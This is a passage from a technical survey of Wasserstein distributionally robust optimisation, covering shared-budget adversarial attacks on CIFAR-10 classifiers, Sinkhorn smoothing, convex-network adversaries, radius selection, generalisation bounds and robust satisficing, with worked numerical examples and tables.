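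Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, measured how much a budget shared across images helps an attacker. They tested leading models from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks with a separate limit for each image. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The shared-budget attack was based on the small-radius approximation from the previous section, so it moved images farther when their loss was steeper.

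| Distance between images | Radius | Accuracy, separate limits | Accuracy, shared order-2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 8/255 | 57.66% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean | 1/2 | 75.78% | 61.69% |

Robustness to one kind of attack therefore carried over only partly to the other. Training against a shared budget might close the gap. Bai and colleagues propose two ways to do this but do not test them.

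Even the lower figures may be too optimistic, because any attack that stays within the budget gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. When Bai and colleagues first ran the shared-budget attack with a standard attack loss, accuracy appeared to be about 79% for both distances, which is higher than under separate limits. The true worst-case accuracy cannot be higher, because the order-2 ball contains the order-infinity ball of the same radius. The standard loss can keep increasing after an image is misclassified, so the attack used some of the budget on images the network already got wrong. Bai and colleagues obtained the figures in the table after making the loss constant for misclassified images.

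Bai and colleagues also derive an estimate of the lowest possible accuracy from the gradients. Computing it for a batch of 100 images takes at most about 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 to 40 minutes for a standard suite of attacks. But the estimate is reliable only for small radii. At a radius of 8/255, it exceeded the accuracy measured under attack for some networks, so it is not a certificate.

### Entropic smoothing

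Another approach replaces the highest penalised loss with a weighted average that gives most of the weight to high values. For each record $z_i$, choose a distribution $\pi_i$ of random destinations, such as a normal distribution centred on $z_i$. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon\log\mathbb{E}_{\zeta\sim\pi_i}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda c(z_i,\zeta)}{\varepsilon}\right)\right].$$

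The exponential magnifies differences between destinations, so the worst ones dominate the average. The parameter ε, often called the temperature, controls how strongly they dominate. A training program can draw random destinations, weight each one by its exponential, and update the model with the weighted average of the gradients, so it no longer needs to find a maximum.

This average cannot exceed the true supremum, so smoothing makes the adversary weaker. Suppose half the random destinations have a penalised loss of 1 and the other half 0. The supremum is 1, but the smoothed value is 0.62 at ε = 1, 0.93 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99 at ε = 0.01. More generally, if the destinations with a penalised loss of at least $v$ have probability $m$ under $\pi_i$, the smoothed value is at least $v-\varepsilon\log(1/m)$. If only one random destination in a million is that bad, this lower bound is about $14\varepsilon$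 below $v$. The smoothed objective can be lower than the worst expected loss, so it does not certify an upper bound on that loss.

Lowering ε reduces this bias but makes training noisier, because a few random destinations then carry nearly all the weight. Villuendas and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of the gradient estimates that grows exponentially as ε shrinks. Using a finite number of draws adds another bias, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean.

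Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build the smoothing into the ambiguity set itself. They replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance

$$W_\varepsilon(\hat P,Q)=\min_\gamma\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(Z,Z')]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\Vert\,\hat P\otimes\nu)\Big\},$$

where γ ranges over couplings of the nominal distribution $\hat P$ and $Q$, ν is a reference measure chosen by the modeller, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises plans that concentrate on a few destinations. The dual problem has almost the same form as the smoothed objective above, but its temperature is $\lambda\varepsilon$ instead of ε because the divergence counts towards the transport budget. As ε approaches zero, it becomes the dual problem of Wasserstein DRO, provided that ν covers all possible data.

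If ν is continuous, the training sample lies outside every Sinkhorn ball, because a plan that leaves each record in place has infinite divergence. With squared Euclidean cost and no limits on the data, the smallest non-empty ball contains only the sample with normally distributed noise added to each record. A larger ball lets the adversary tilt this noise towards points with high loss.

The worst-case distribution in a Sinkhorn ball has a smooth density, which Wang and colleagues see as an advantage. They worry that standard Wasserstein DRO, whose worst case is typically discrete, protects against the wrong kind of distribution when the real data are continuous and leads to needlessly cautious decisions.

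However, a discrete worst case is not in itself a flaw. The Wasserstein guarantee also covers the continuous distributions in the ball, and if the loss is continuous, blurring a discrete worst case very slightly gives a continuous distribution that is almost as harmful. The performance of the resulting models matters more. Wang and colleagues report better out-of-sample results for Sinkhorn DRO than for standard Wasserstein DRO on inventory, portfolio and image classification problems. In a later CIFAR-10 comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, Sinkhorn DRO classified 49.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 48.9% for the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues, but took almost five times as long to train.

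### Constrained decisions and software

Smoothing also helps when the decision must satisfy complicated constraints. In a traffic assignment problem, for example, the planned flows must carry every traveller from origin to destination. An ordinary gradient step would usually break such a constraint, and finding the nearest feasible plan can take a lot of computation. Villuendas and colleagues instead use the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, it uses the current gradient as a set of weights, finds the feasible plan with the smallest weighted total, and moves part of the way towards that plan. This means finding shortest paths for traffic, or a minimum spanning tree for a network that must connect all its points, and both are quick to compute.

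The gradients are noisy because they come from random destinations and small batches of data, so the algorithm averages each new gradient with earlier ones. The gap to the best value of the smoothed objective shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed bound on the gap takes eight times as many steps.

The convergence proof also limits the sampling noise. With squared Euclidean cost, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $d$ uncertain numbers, the transport budget must exceed $\sigma^2d$, so for a fixed budget, a larger $d$ allows less noise. One of the spanning-tree problems has 331 edges and a cost for every pair of edges, so $d = 331^2 = 109{,}561$. With the budget of 10 used for these problems, the proof covers only noise with a standard deviation below 0.01.

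Villuendas and colleagues tested the method on the road network of Sioux Falls, with 24 junctions and 76 links. The ordinary solution had lower travel costs than the robust one on the training data, but on shifted test data its average cost was 1.92 million, compared with 1.04 million for the robust one. They also compared the methods on spanning tree problems, using graphs with 50 points and ten edge densities. The robust solutions were better on average at every density, although the size of the advantage varied a good deal.

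These results show that the algorithm works on problems that earlier methods could not handle. The results are weaker evidence of how it performs under real shifts, because Villuendas and colleagues constructed the shifts themselves, tuned the radius in validation experiments and compared their method only with ordinary training. They note that ordinary training can generalise well when the constraints leave few feasible solutions.

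Software has made these methods easier to try. The open-source Python library skwdro uses entropic smoothing and works with models written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. Another library, dro, offers Wasserstein, divergence-based and other robust methods for regression and classification through a single interface.

### Adversaries that coordinate their moves

The gradient ascent method of Sinha and colleagues perturbs each record independently. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that this can move records farther than necessary when λ is too small for the inner problem to be concave. Swapping two records' destinations leaves the resulting distribution, and therefore its expected loss, unchanged. If the swap reduces the total squared distance, it also lowers the transport penalty. An optimal transport plan is therefore cyclically monotone, meaning that no rearrangement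 of its destinations would reduce the total squared distance.

Their two-dimensional example has a loss with a peak of height 200 on the right and a peak of height 500 on the left. With λ = 3, gradient ascent moves the record at (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98), near the lower peak, and the record at (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00), near the higher one, so the two records swap sides.

| Adversary's plan | Total squared distance | Average penalised loss |
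|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent for each record | 36.6 | 259 |
| Same destinations, swapped | 28.0 | 272 |
| Both records sent to (−3.96, −2.00) | 43.4 | 403 |

Swapping the destinations helps a little, but sending both records towards the higher peak helps much more.

Their first algorithm, multi-start particle ascent, uses both kinds of improvement. It alternates between gradient ascent and a step in which every record in a batch may adopt the best destination found by any other record. They prove that for any positive λ it comes arbitrarily close to the best plan, with a probability that approaches 1 as the batch grows. But for images with thousands of pixel values, even a large batch covers very little of the space of possible images, so this guarantee is probably of little use in practice.

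Their other algorithm trains a second neural network as the adversary. The network represents a convex function whose gradient at each record gives that record's destination. The gradient of a convex function is always cyclically monotone, so the adversary cannot waste transport in this way. Unlike a separate search for each record, the trained map can also perturb records it was not trained on.

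They compared these methods on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to move each test image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1% | 0.2% | not reported |
| Separate limit for each image | 90.1% | 50.3% | 659 |
| Penalised, independent gradient ascent | 90.1% | 48.9% | 1,320 |
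| Penalised, unrestricted network as adversary | 89.5% | 44.3% | 11,051 |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4% | 54.5% | 3,612 |
| Gradient of a convex network as adversary | 91.4% | 57.7% | 4,037 |

The convex adversary improved accuracy under attack by almost nine percentage points over independent gradient ascent, but took about three times as long to train. Ordinary training was still more accurate than every robust method on two newly collected test sets.

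Wasted transport explains only part of the differences between methods. One related sampling method wasted the most transport in the comparison, yet had the third-highest accuracy under attack. The attack also limited each image separately, whereas the penalised methods train against a shared budget, a mismatch Bai and colleagues had criticised earlier. The comparison therefore does not show which method best resists the shifts it was trained against.

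Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also repeated the cart-pole task, training on a range of pole masses and lengths. The convex adversary gave the longest average episodes under every change to the physics, including poles heavier or shorter than any in training. Multi-start particle ascent came second.

### Generating samples from a shifted distribution

A neural network adversary can also help people examine a decision, because it can generate as many shifted scenarios as they need. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) develops this idea for operations research. It uses generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling a given distribution, to represent the nominal distribution and to transform it into a shifted one. If $U$ is a draw from the nominal distribution and $T$ is the learned map, then $T(U)$ is a draw from the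 shifted distribution.

In the simplest case, $T$ adds a fixed amount to demand. A more flexible map can change many quantities together while preserving patterns such as the order of events over time. To build a stress test, the modeller trains $T$ to raise the expected loss while penalising the distance it moves the data. The resulting scenarios show which changes would harm a decision most. If experts consider some of them impossible, the ground cost may be unsuitable.

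However, a trained map does not provide a certificate. It may miss the worst distribution because the network is too simple or because training stops at a local maximum, so a decision that performs well on the generated scenarios could still fail under another distribution at the same transport distance. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, for example, training against the unrestricted network gave the lowest accuracy under attack of all the robust methods and took the longest.

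## What the radius means and what the guarantees promise

The basic guarantee of Wasserstein DRO applies when the target distribution $P_T$ lies in the ball. In that case, for every model $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_T}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

*Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states that its decision rules are protected against sampling error and moderate shifts whenever the test distribution is in the ball.

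The inequality holds for all models at once, so it holds for the model that training selects. It requires that the target lie within distance $r$ of the sample under the chosen ground cost, and that the number on the right be at least the true worst case. Exact programs supply such a number, but gradient ascent on a neural network may return one that is too low.

Kuhn and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging a decision. Out-of-sample disappointment is the amount by which the real loss exceeds the promised loss, and excess risk is the amount by which the real loss exceeds that of the best possible decision. The inequality concerns only disappointment. A newsvendor who orders nothing expects no profit and makes none, so he is never disappointed, however much money he could have made. Villuendas and colleagues found in traffic and spanning-tree experiments that costs on new data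 were higher than promised with ordinary training and lower than promised with the robust method.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, add that the inequality still holds when the radius is very large, but the bound may then be far above the real loss.

### How far a sample lies from its source

Suppose first that nothing shifts, so the ball has to cover only the distance between the source and a sample from it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the necessary radius from a theorem of Fournier and Guillin. The theorem assumes that extreme values are exponentially rare, which is automatic for bounded data. For records of $d$ numbers (with a slightly different formula at $d=2$) and a large enough sample, the order-1 ball contains the source with probability at least $1-\beta$ if

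$$r=\left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\,n}\right)^{1/\max(2,d)}.$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and on how rare extreme values are, but not on $n$.

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99.9% at most triples the logarithm, which in 20 dimensions increases the radius by less than 6%. Shrinking the radius, however, can require an enormous amount of data. The table gives the factor $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ by which a sample of size $n$ reduces the radius.

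| Numbers per record | 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The slow rate comes from geometry, and a better proof would not remove it. Take a uniform distribution on a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Points in the cube are on average 0.48 from its centre, so a single record at the centre is within 0.48 of the whole distribution. Halving every side divides the cube into $2^{20}$ smaller cubes, or about a million. With one record at the centre of each, the average distance from a point to its nearest record is still 0.24. No coupling can have a smaller average distance, so a ball around these million records needs a radius of about 0.24 to contain the uniform distribution. Randomly drawn records are less evenly spaced and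 need a larger radius. Halving the distance again would take about a trillion records.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do not recommend using this radius in practice. The known constants are larger than necessary, so the ball fails to contain the source much less often than the formula allows. The certificate can also be valid when the source lies outside the ball, and the formula does not depend on the values in the sample. They advise choosing the radius by cross-validation or by bootstrapping, which resamples the data.

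### Ways to a smaller radius

Most problems don't require the ball to cover the entire source distribution. A linear model uses the features only through the number $\theta\cdot x$, so the ball has to account for sampling error only in one-dimensional projections of the data. Kuhn and colleagues cite proofs that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, whatever the number of features. If a model depends on $k$ linear combinations of the features, with $k$ above 2, the rate is $n^{-1/k}$, which is 0.01 for a million records and three combinations.

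Another approach requires the ball to contain some distribution for which the source's best parameters are also optimal, but not necessarily the source itself. When estimating a mean by minimising squared error, the best parameter is the source mean, so any distribution with that mean will do. Shifting every record by the difference between the source mean and the sample mean produces one, and the transport distance is exactly the size of that difference. For a million random records from the 20-dimensional cube, this distance is almost always below 0.001, compared with the 0.24 or more needed to cover the whole distribution. The smaller radius gives a confidence region for the best parameters, but the ball may not contain the source, so the basic guarantee no longer bounds the loss.

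Dimension-free bounds are derived from the losses directly. For one fixed model with a well-behaved loss, the sample average usually lies within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the expected loss, in any dimension. The robust objective adds a term of about the radius times the slope of the loss, so a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ can offset the sampling error even if the source is outside the ball. But training selects from many models, so the proof has to cover all of them, using a measure of how rich the model class is. This measure can be very large for neural networks.

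All these radii shrink to zero as data accumulate, and the robust term's effect depends on how fast they shrink. According to an analysis by Blanchet and Shapiro, summarised by Kuhn and colleagues, the robust method behaves like ordinary training in large samples if the radius shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. If the radius shrinks at exactly that rate, the robust term is comparable to the sampling noise, and if it shrinks more slowly, the robust term dominates.

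A lasting shift needs a radius that does not vanish. Li and colleagues mention recent dimension-independent bounds by Azizian and colleagues that allow such a radius, and the certificate of Sinha and colleagues also holds at a fixed radius. Both results take the radius as given. They bound the loss under distributions within that radius but do not establish whether the target distribution is one of them.

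### Covering a target that has moved

The distance from the sample to the target is at most the distance from the sample to the source plus the distance $D$ from source to target. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore set the radius to $D$ plus the sampling term above. They then bound the robust model's excess loss, which is how much worse it does on the target than the best model for that target.

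The proof has three steps. If the target distribution is in the ball, the robust model's target loss is at most its worst-case loss over the ball. Robust training picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss, so that loss is no higher than the worst-case loss of the model that does best on the target. Finally, two distributions in a ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart, so the best model's worst-case loss exceeds its target loss by at most $2r$ times the steepest slope of its loss. The robust model's target loss therefore exceeds the best model's target loss by at most the same amount.

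The only slope in the robust model's bound is that of the best model for the target. The standard bound for ordinary training also includes the steepest slope of any model in the class, since training might select that model. Suppose the best model for the target has a slope of 2, the class allows slopes up to 10, $D$ is 0.1 and the sample is so large that sampling error is negligible. The excess loss is at most $2\times0.1\times2=0.4$ for the robust model and $(10+2)\times0.1=1.2$ for the ordinary one. Zeng and Lam consider this a potentially significant benefit of robust training under shift.

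One of their simulations, which has no shift, shows a real benefit. The loss is $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-v\rVert^2+z\cdot(\theta-v)$, where $v$ is a known vector and $z$ is random noise with mean zero. At $\theta=v$ the loss is zero for every value of $z$, so an adversary who moves the data cannot raise it. Ordinary training fits the sample mean of the noise, which differs from zero by chance. With 200 records and the widest noise they tried, ordinary training had an excess loss of around 10, and a robust method had one below $10^{-20}$. That method used a ball based on another distance between distributions, but a large enough Wasserstein ball would also lead to $\theta=v$. This is about the most favourable case possible for robust training, because the best model is also the one least sensitive to the data.

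But ordinary training also has a stability bound. For any model, however it was trained, the target loss exceeds the source loss by at most $D$ times the slope of that model's loss. After training, the bound can therefore use the slope of the fitted model's loss instead of the steepest slope in the class. If ordinary training returns a model whose loss has a slope of 2, its bound in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.4, the same as for the robust model.

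### What a larger radius buys and costs

Li and colleagues follow the excess target loss as the radius changes, without requiring the ball to contain the target. They use order 1 and assume that the data and the losses are bounded and that no decision's loss has a slope above $L$. Let $J_S$ and $J_T$ be the lowest achievable losses on the source and the target. For ordinary training, they prove

$$\text{excess target loss}\;\le\;L\,D+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}.$$

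For Wasserstein DRO, the bound is

$$\text{excess target loss}\;\le\;L\cdot\operatorname{dist}(P_T,\text{ball})+\Lambda_r+(J_S-J_T)+\text{sampling error}.$$

The ball here is centred on the source distribution, and $\operatorname{dist}(P_T,\text{ball})$ is the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in it. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is how much moving the data within the ball can raise the loss of the best source decision. The sampling error in both bounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the theorem avoids the slow rate for covering a distribution.

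Suppose $L=2$, $D=0.3$, and the loss of the best source decision has a slope of 1, so the penalty equals $r$. If the data space has no gaps, each 0.1 added to the radius brings the ball 0.1 closer to the target until the ball reaches it.

| Radius | $L$ times the remaining distance | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

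The sum is lowest when the radius equals the true distance. This theorem improves on earlier bounds, which only grew with the radius and so gave no reason to choose a positive one.

The robust bound does not prove that the robust decision is better than the ordinary one, because it also covers the best source decision. That decision's loss also has slope at most $L$, so its target loss is at most its worst loss in the ball plus $L$ times the remaining distance, the same two terms that the robust bound contains. With plenty of source data, ordinary training finds that decision or one very close to it. Every value in the last column therefore limits the excess loss of both methods, apart from the shared terms. Showing that one method does better requires comparing the losses themselves.

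### An example with a single data point

In an example from Li and colleagues, the two methods make the same decision but have different bounds. The decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and all the source probability is at $z=1$. Ordinary training chooses $x=1$, which has no loss on the source.

The slope of the loss in $z$ is $x$. An adversary with radius $r$ can therefore raise the loss from $1-x$ to

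$$(1-x)+rx=1-(1-r)x.$$

For every radius below 1, this expression is lowest at $x=1$, so the robust method gives the same decision as ordinary training. At a radius of 1, all decisions have the same worst-case loss. Above 1, the robust method switches to $x=0$, where the loss is 1 however the data shift.

If the target has all its probability at a point $a$, the loss of $x=1$ is $|a-1|$, and the bound for ordinary training equals this loss. At radii $r$ below 1, the robust bound is the larger of $|a-1|$ and $r$. It exceeds the ordinary bound when the shift is smaller than the radius and equals it otherwise, even though the decision and its loss are the same under both methods.

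Radii above 1 do change the outcome. The jump to $x=0$ lowers the loss from 2 to 1 when the target is at 3, but raises it from 0.2 to 1 when the target is at 1.2. Li and colleagues leave this range out of their comparison because the solution does not depend on the data.

### Limiting how fast the loss grows

Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the radius with a loss τ that the modeller is willing to accept. It looks for the decision with the smallest number $k$ such that

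$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\;\le\;\tau+k\,W_1(Q,\hat P)\qquad\text{for every distribution }Q.$$

Choosing $Q=\hat P$ shows that the average training loss must not exceed τ. For other distributions, the loss may exceed τ by at most $k$ per unit of distance from $\hat P$, so the guarantee covers every distribution but weakens steadily with distance. Wang and Wang similarly bound a model's loss by combining the distance between the nominal and true distributions with a measure of the model's sensitivity.

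For logistic regression with fixed labels and no limits on the inputs, satisficing minimises $\lVert\theta\rVert_*$ while keeping the average training loss at or below τ. Wasserstein DRO minimises the average training loss plus $r\lVert\theta\rVert_*$. For convex problems, Li and colleagues cite a proof that the two methods give the same solution for suitable values of τ and $r$. The practical difference is whether the modeller finds τ or $r$ easier to choose.

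In the one-point example, accepting a training loss of up to 0.6 means $x$ must be at least 0.4. Satisficing gives $x=0.4$, the allowed value with the smallest slope. The table compares this with $x=1$, the solution from both ordinary training and Wasserstein DRO at a radius of 0.5.

| Position of the target | Loss of $x=1$ | DRO bound, radius 0.5 | Loss of $x=0.4$ | Satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
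| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Satisficing does better under the two large shifts and worse in the other three rows. Someone who expected only small shifts would have no reason to accept a loss of 0.6.

Li and colleagues compare DRO with satisficing when the modeller knows the distance $D$ of the shift but not its direction. They set the DRO radius to $D$ and the satisficing target τ to the ordinary solution's worst loss in the ball of radius $D$. The penalties in the two bounds are then nearly equal, but the satisficing bound has an extra term $kD$, which favours DRO.

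If the direction is known but the distance is not, the modeller has to guess the distance. The bounds favour satisficing if the guess is at most $1-k/L$ times the true distance, or 40% of it when $k=0.6L$. If the guess is right or too high, the ball covers the target, but the DRO penalty is at least as large as the satisficing one, and the theory does not establish which total is smaller.

The simulation tested this on a newsvendor selling two products, each with an average demand of 50. Each unit left over costs 1, and each unit short costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The newsvendor can stock at most 105 units in total. An unrestricted order-1 ball leaves the newsvendor's decision unchanged, so the adversary could only shift the means of a normal distribution, which means the simulation does not test a standard Wasserstein ball.

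When the distance was known and the shifts went in 500 random directions, DRO generally had lower target losses than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. DRO stocked more of product 2, whose shortages are the most expensive. This helped a lot when demand for product 2 rose and did some harm when demand for product 1 rose. The gains outweighed the harm as the shifts became larger.

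With the direction known, the result depended on whether the shift matched that precaution. When demand rose mainly for product 2 and the guessed distance was much too small, both robust methods improved on ordinary training, and satisficing could outperform DRO. When demand rose mainly for product 1, a large overestimate made both methods worse than ordinary training, and satisficing deteriorated faster.

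A larger experiment modelled ten shops that order stock in advance and can later move goods between shops or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand was higher in the target than in the source. Neither DRO nor satisficing was cheaper in every case, even though the direction of the shift was known. Both generally lowered total cost when the guessed increase was too small, and satisficing was cheaper than DRO when it was much too small. When the guess was too large and advance orders were priced at 5 per unit, DRO led to so much stock being ordered that it cost more than ordinary training. At 20 per unit, the DRO orders were smaller, and DRO could be cheaper than satisficing.

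### Information that can set the radius

Li and colleagues needed a distance or a direction before they could choose either method's setting. They cite a result that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, and the earlier test-score example shows why. In the source data, half the people score 0 and are low earners, and the other half score 0.2 and are high earners. The target could be identical to the source, or it could have the relation between score and earnings reversed, and the source data would be the same in either case. Any classifier's error rates on these two targets add up to 100%, so one that makes no errors on the first gets everyone wrong on the second, and vice versa.

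The choice of radius determines which risk the modeller takes. With fixed labels and order 1, the best classifier that uses the score has its boundary at 0.1, and an adversary with radius $r$ can raise that classifier's error rate to $10r$ (up to 100%). Giving everyone the same prediction has a worst-case error rate of 50% at every radius. The robust method therefore uses the score when the radius is below 0.05 and ignores it above that.

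| Radius | Prediction | Error if nothing changes | Error if the relation reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | follows the score | 0% | 100% |
| Above 0.05 | same for everyone | 50% | 50% |

Cross-validation on source records would favour the first row, because the held-out records come from the same distribution as the training records. It is a sensible way to choose a radius that limits overfitting, but it provides no information about later changes in the distribution.

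Records of past shifts can provide such information. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that a radius predicted from data gives a valid bound with probability $1-\beta$ if it is at least as large as the true distance with that probability. Suppose a firm has measured 19 year-to-year shifts. If the next shift is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, a radius equal to the largest past shift will be at least as large as the next one with probability 95%. The assumption fails if an unprecedented event causes the next shift. The ball may also need to be so large that it contains many implausible distributions.

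The past distances are hard to measure in high dimensions. Two independent samples of a million records from the same uniform distribution on the 20-dimensional cube are on average at least 0.24 apart. A firm that treated this distance as a real shift would guard against a large change that never happened. Comparing only a few relevant features reduces this error but misses shifts in the others.

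Unlabelled records from the target are often easier to get than labelled ones, and they can show how far the inputs have moved, but not whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. In the test-score example, they would show no shift. To detect the reversal, the modeller needs some outcomes from the target or knowledge of why the relation might change.

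## Structured shifts: why a uniform ball protects poorly

If a modeller knows the distance from source to target and sets the radius to match, the worst-case bound holds for the target but may still be useless. A ball large enough to contain a big structured shift also contains many other distributions at the same distance, most of which nobody expects to encounter. Guarding against all of them can leave a model with no predictive power, but a smaller ball would exclude the structured shift. This trade-off between coverage and conservatism is the central objection to using Wasserstein DRO against real distribution shift.

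### Two features and a uniform cost

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A stable feature always equals $y$. An unstable feature equals $3y$ in training and $-3y$ in deployment, so a positive record is at $(1,3)$ in training and at $(1,-3)$ in deployment. With fixed labels and Euclidean distance, every record moves 6 units, so the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions is 6.

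For a linear model with weights $\theta=(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, hinge loss, order 1 and no limits on the inputs, the worst expected loss is

$$\max(0,\;1-\theta_1-3\theta_2)+r\lVert\theta\rVert.$$

The training margin $\theta_1+3\theta_2$ is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$ times the norm of the weights. At a radius of 6, each unit of norm therefore adds 6 to the penalty and reduces the training loss by at most 3.16, so the model that minimises the worst-case loss is $\theta=0$, which gives every input a score of zero. The model $\theta=(1,0)$, which uses only the stable feature, has zero loss in both training and deployment, but its worst-case loss is 6 because the adversary can move the stable feature from 1 to −5 without changing the label. Reversing the stable feature takes only 2 units, a third of the distance of the real shift.

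Reducing the radius doesn't help. At every positive radius below 3.16, the best weights are $(0.1,0.3)$, which give a margin of 1 in training and −0.8 in deployment, so the model gets every deployment record wrong. Above 3.16, it makes no predictions. Other common distances give the same pattern, and the shift has a distance of 6 under each.

| Distance between inputs | Weights at small radii | Margin in deployment | Weights are zero above radius |
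|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 0.25 and 0.25 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Euclidean | 0.1 and 0.3 | −0.8 | 3.16 |
| ∞-norm | 0 and 0.33 | −1 | 3 |

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the two features identical in training. The Euclidean method then weights them equally, and their contributions cancel in deployment.

Nonlinear models have the same problem. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) studies an adversary that can move each input up to a fixed distance (order infinity). If the adversary can move two examples from different classes to the same point, any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest achievable error therefore depends on how much of one class the adversary can match with the other. In the two-feature example, moving every record 3.16 units brings both classes to the origin, so no classifier can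 guarantee an error rate below 50% at that radius. Balls of order 1 and 2 with the same radius also contain this merged distribution, so the 50% limit applies to them too.

The zero model is a reasonable answer if every distribution within 6 units is possible. Its hinge loss in deployment is 1, compared with 1.8 for the weights $(0.1,0.3)$. But a modeller who expected only the unstable feature to change has sacrificed performance to guard against other shifts. Li and colleagues measure this excess protection, for the best source decision, as its worst loss in the ball minus its loss under the expected shift. For the stable-feature model, that difference is 6.

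### When robust training adds reliance on an unstable feature

In the two-feature example, ordinary training already relied on the unstable feature, but robust training can also introduce such reliance. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses linear regression in which the outcome depends only on some "core" features, plus independent noise. Other, "spurious" features correlate with the core ones but add no information. With plenty of data, ordinary training ignores the spurious features. Adversarial training gives them weight when perturbations are measured by the 1-norm or the Euclidean norm. Under the ∞-norm, it does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

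The order-2 penalty from the section on exact solutions can make a model rely on a spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature is the core feature plus some noise, and the model shifts a small weight $t$ from the core feature to the spurious one. The root mean squared error rises in proportion to $t^2$, but the Euclidean norm of the weights falls in proportion to $t$. At any positive radius, a small enough shift therefore lowers the sum of the error and the penalty. If the ∞-norm measures movement, the penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which the shift leaves unchanged. But a spurious feature on a larger scale needs less weight to make the same contribution to the prediction, so using it lowers the penalty in this case too.

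Moayeri and colleagues also examined twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. The classifiers relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, especially when trained with Euclidean perturbations.

The effect has exceptions. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) trained a linear classifier on simulated data, perturbed the data to worsen that classifier's performance, and trained a second classifier on the result. With ∞-norm perturbations and a moderate spurious correlation, the second classifier relied less on the spurious feature over a broad range of settings. With a very strong correlation, it still did so if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one.

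A uniform cost therefore favours features that are large or clearly separated in training, whether or not they are stable. If the smaller feature in the two-feature example had reversed instead, all three small-radius models in the table would classify every deployment record correctly.

### The charge of over-pessimism

*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual Wasserstein ball must be so large to contain real shifts that the model becomes "over-pessimistic". The paper attributes this to treating all features equally. If a stable feature changed in reality, the outcome would change with it, but the adversary changes the feature and keeps the old outcome, which produces records that contradict the stable relation between them.

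One way to avoid such records is to draw a new outcome for each moved input from the true $p(y\mid x)$. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) studies this kind of adversary, under which the best possible model is the same whatever the shift. The approach is difficult to use for training because $p(y\mid x)$ is what the model is supposed to learn.

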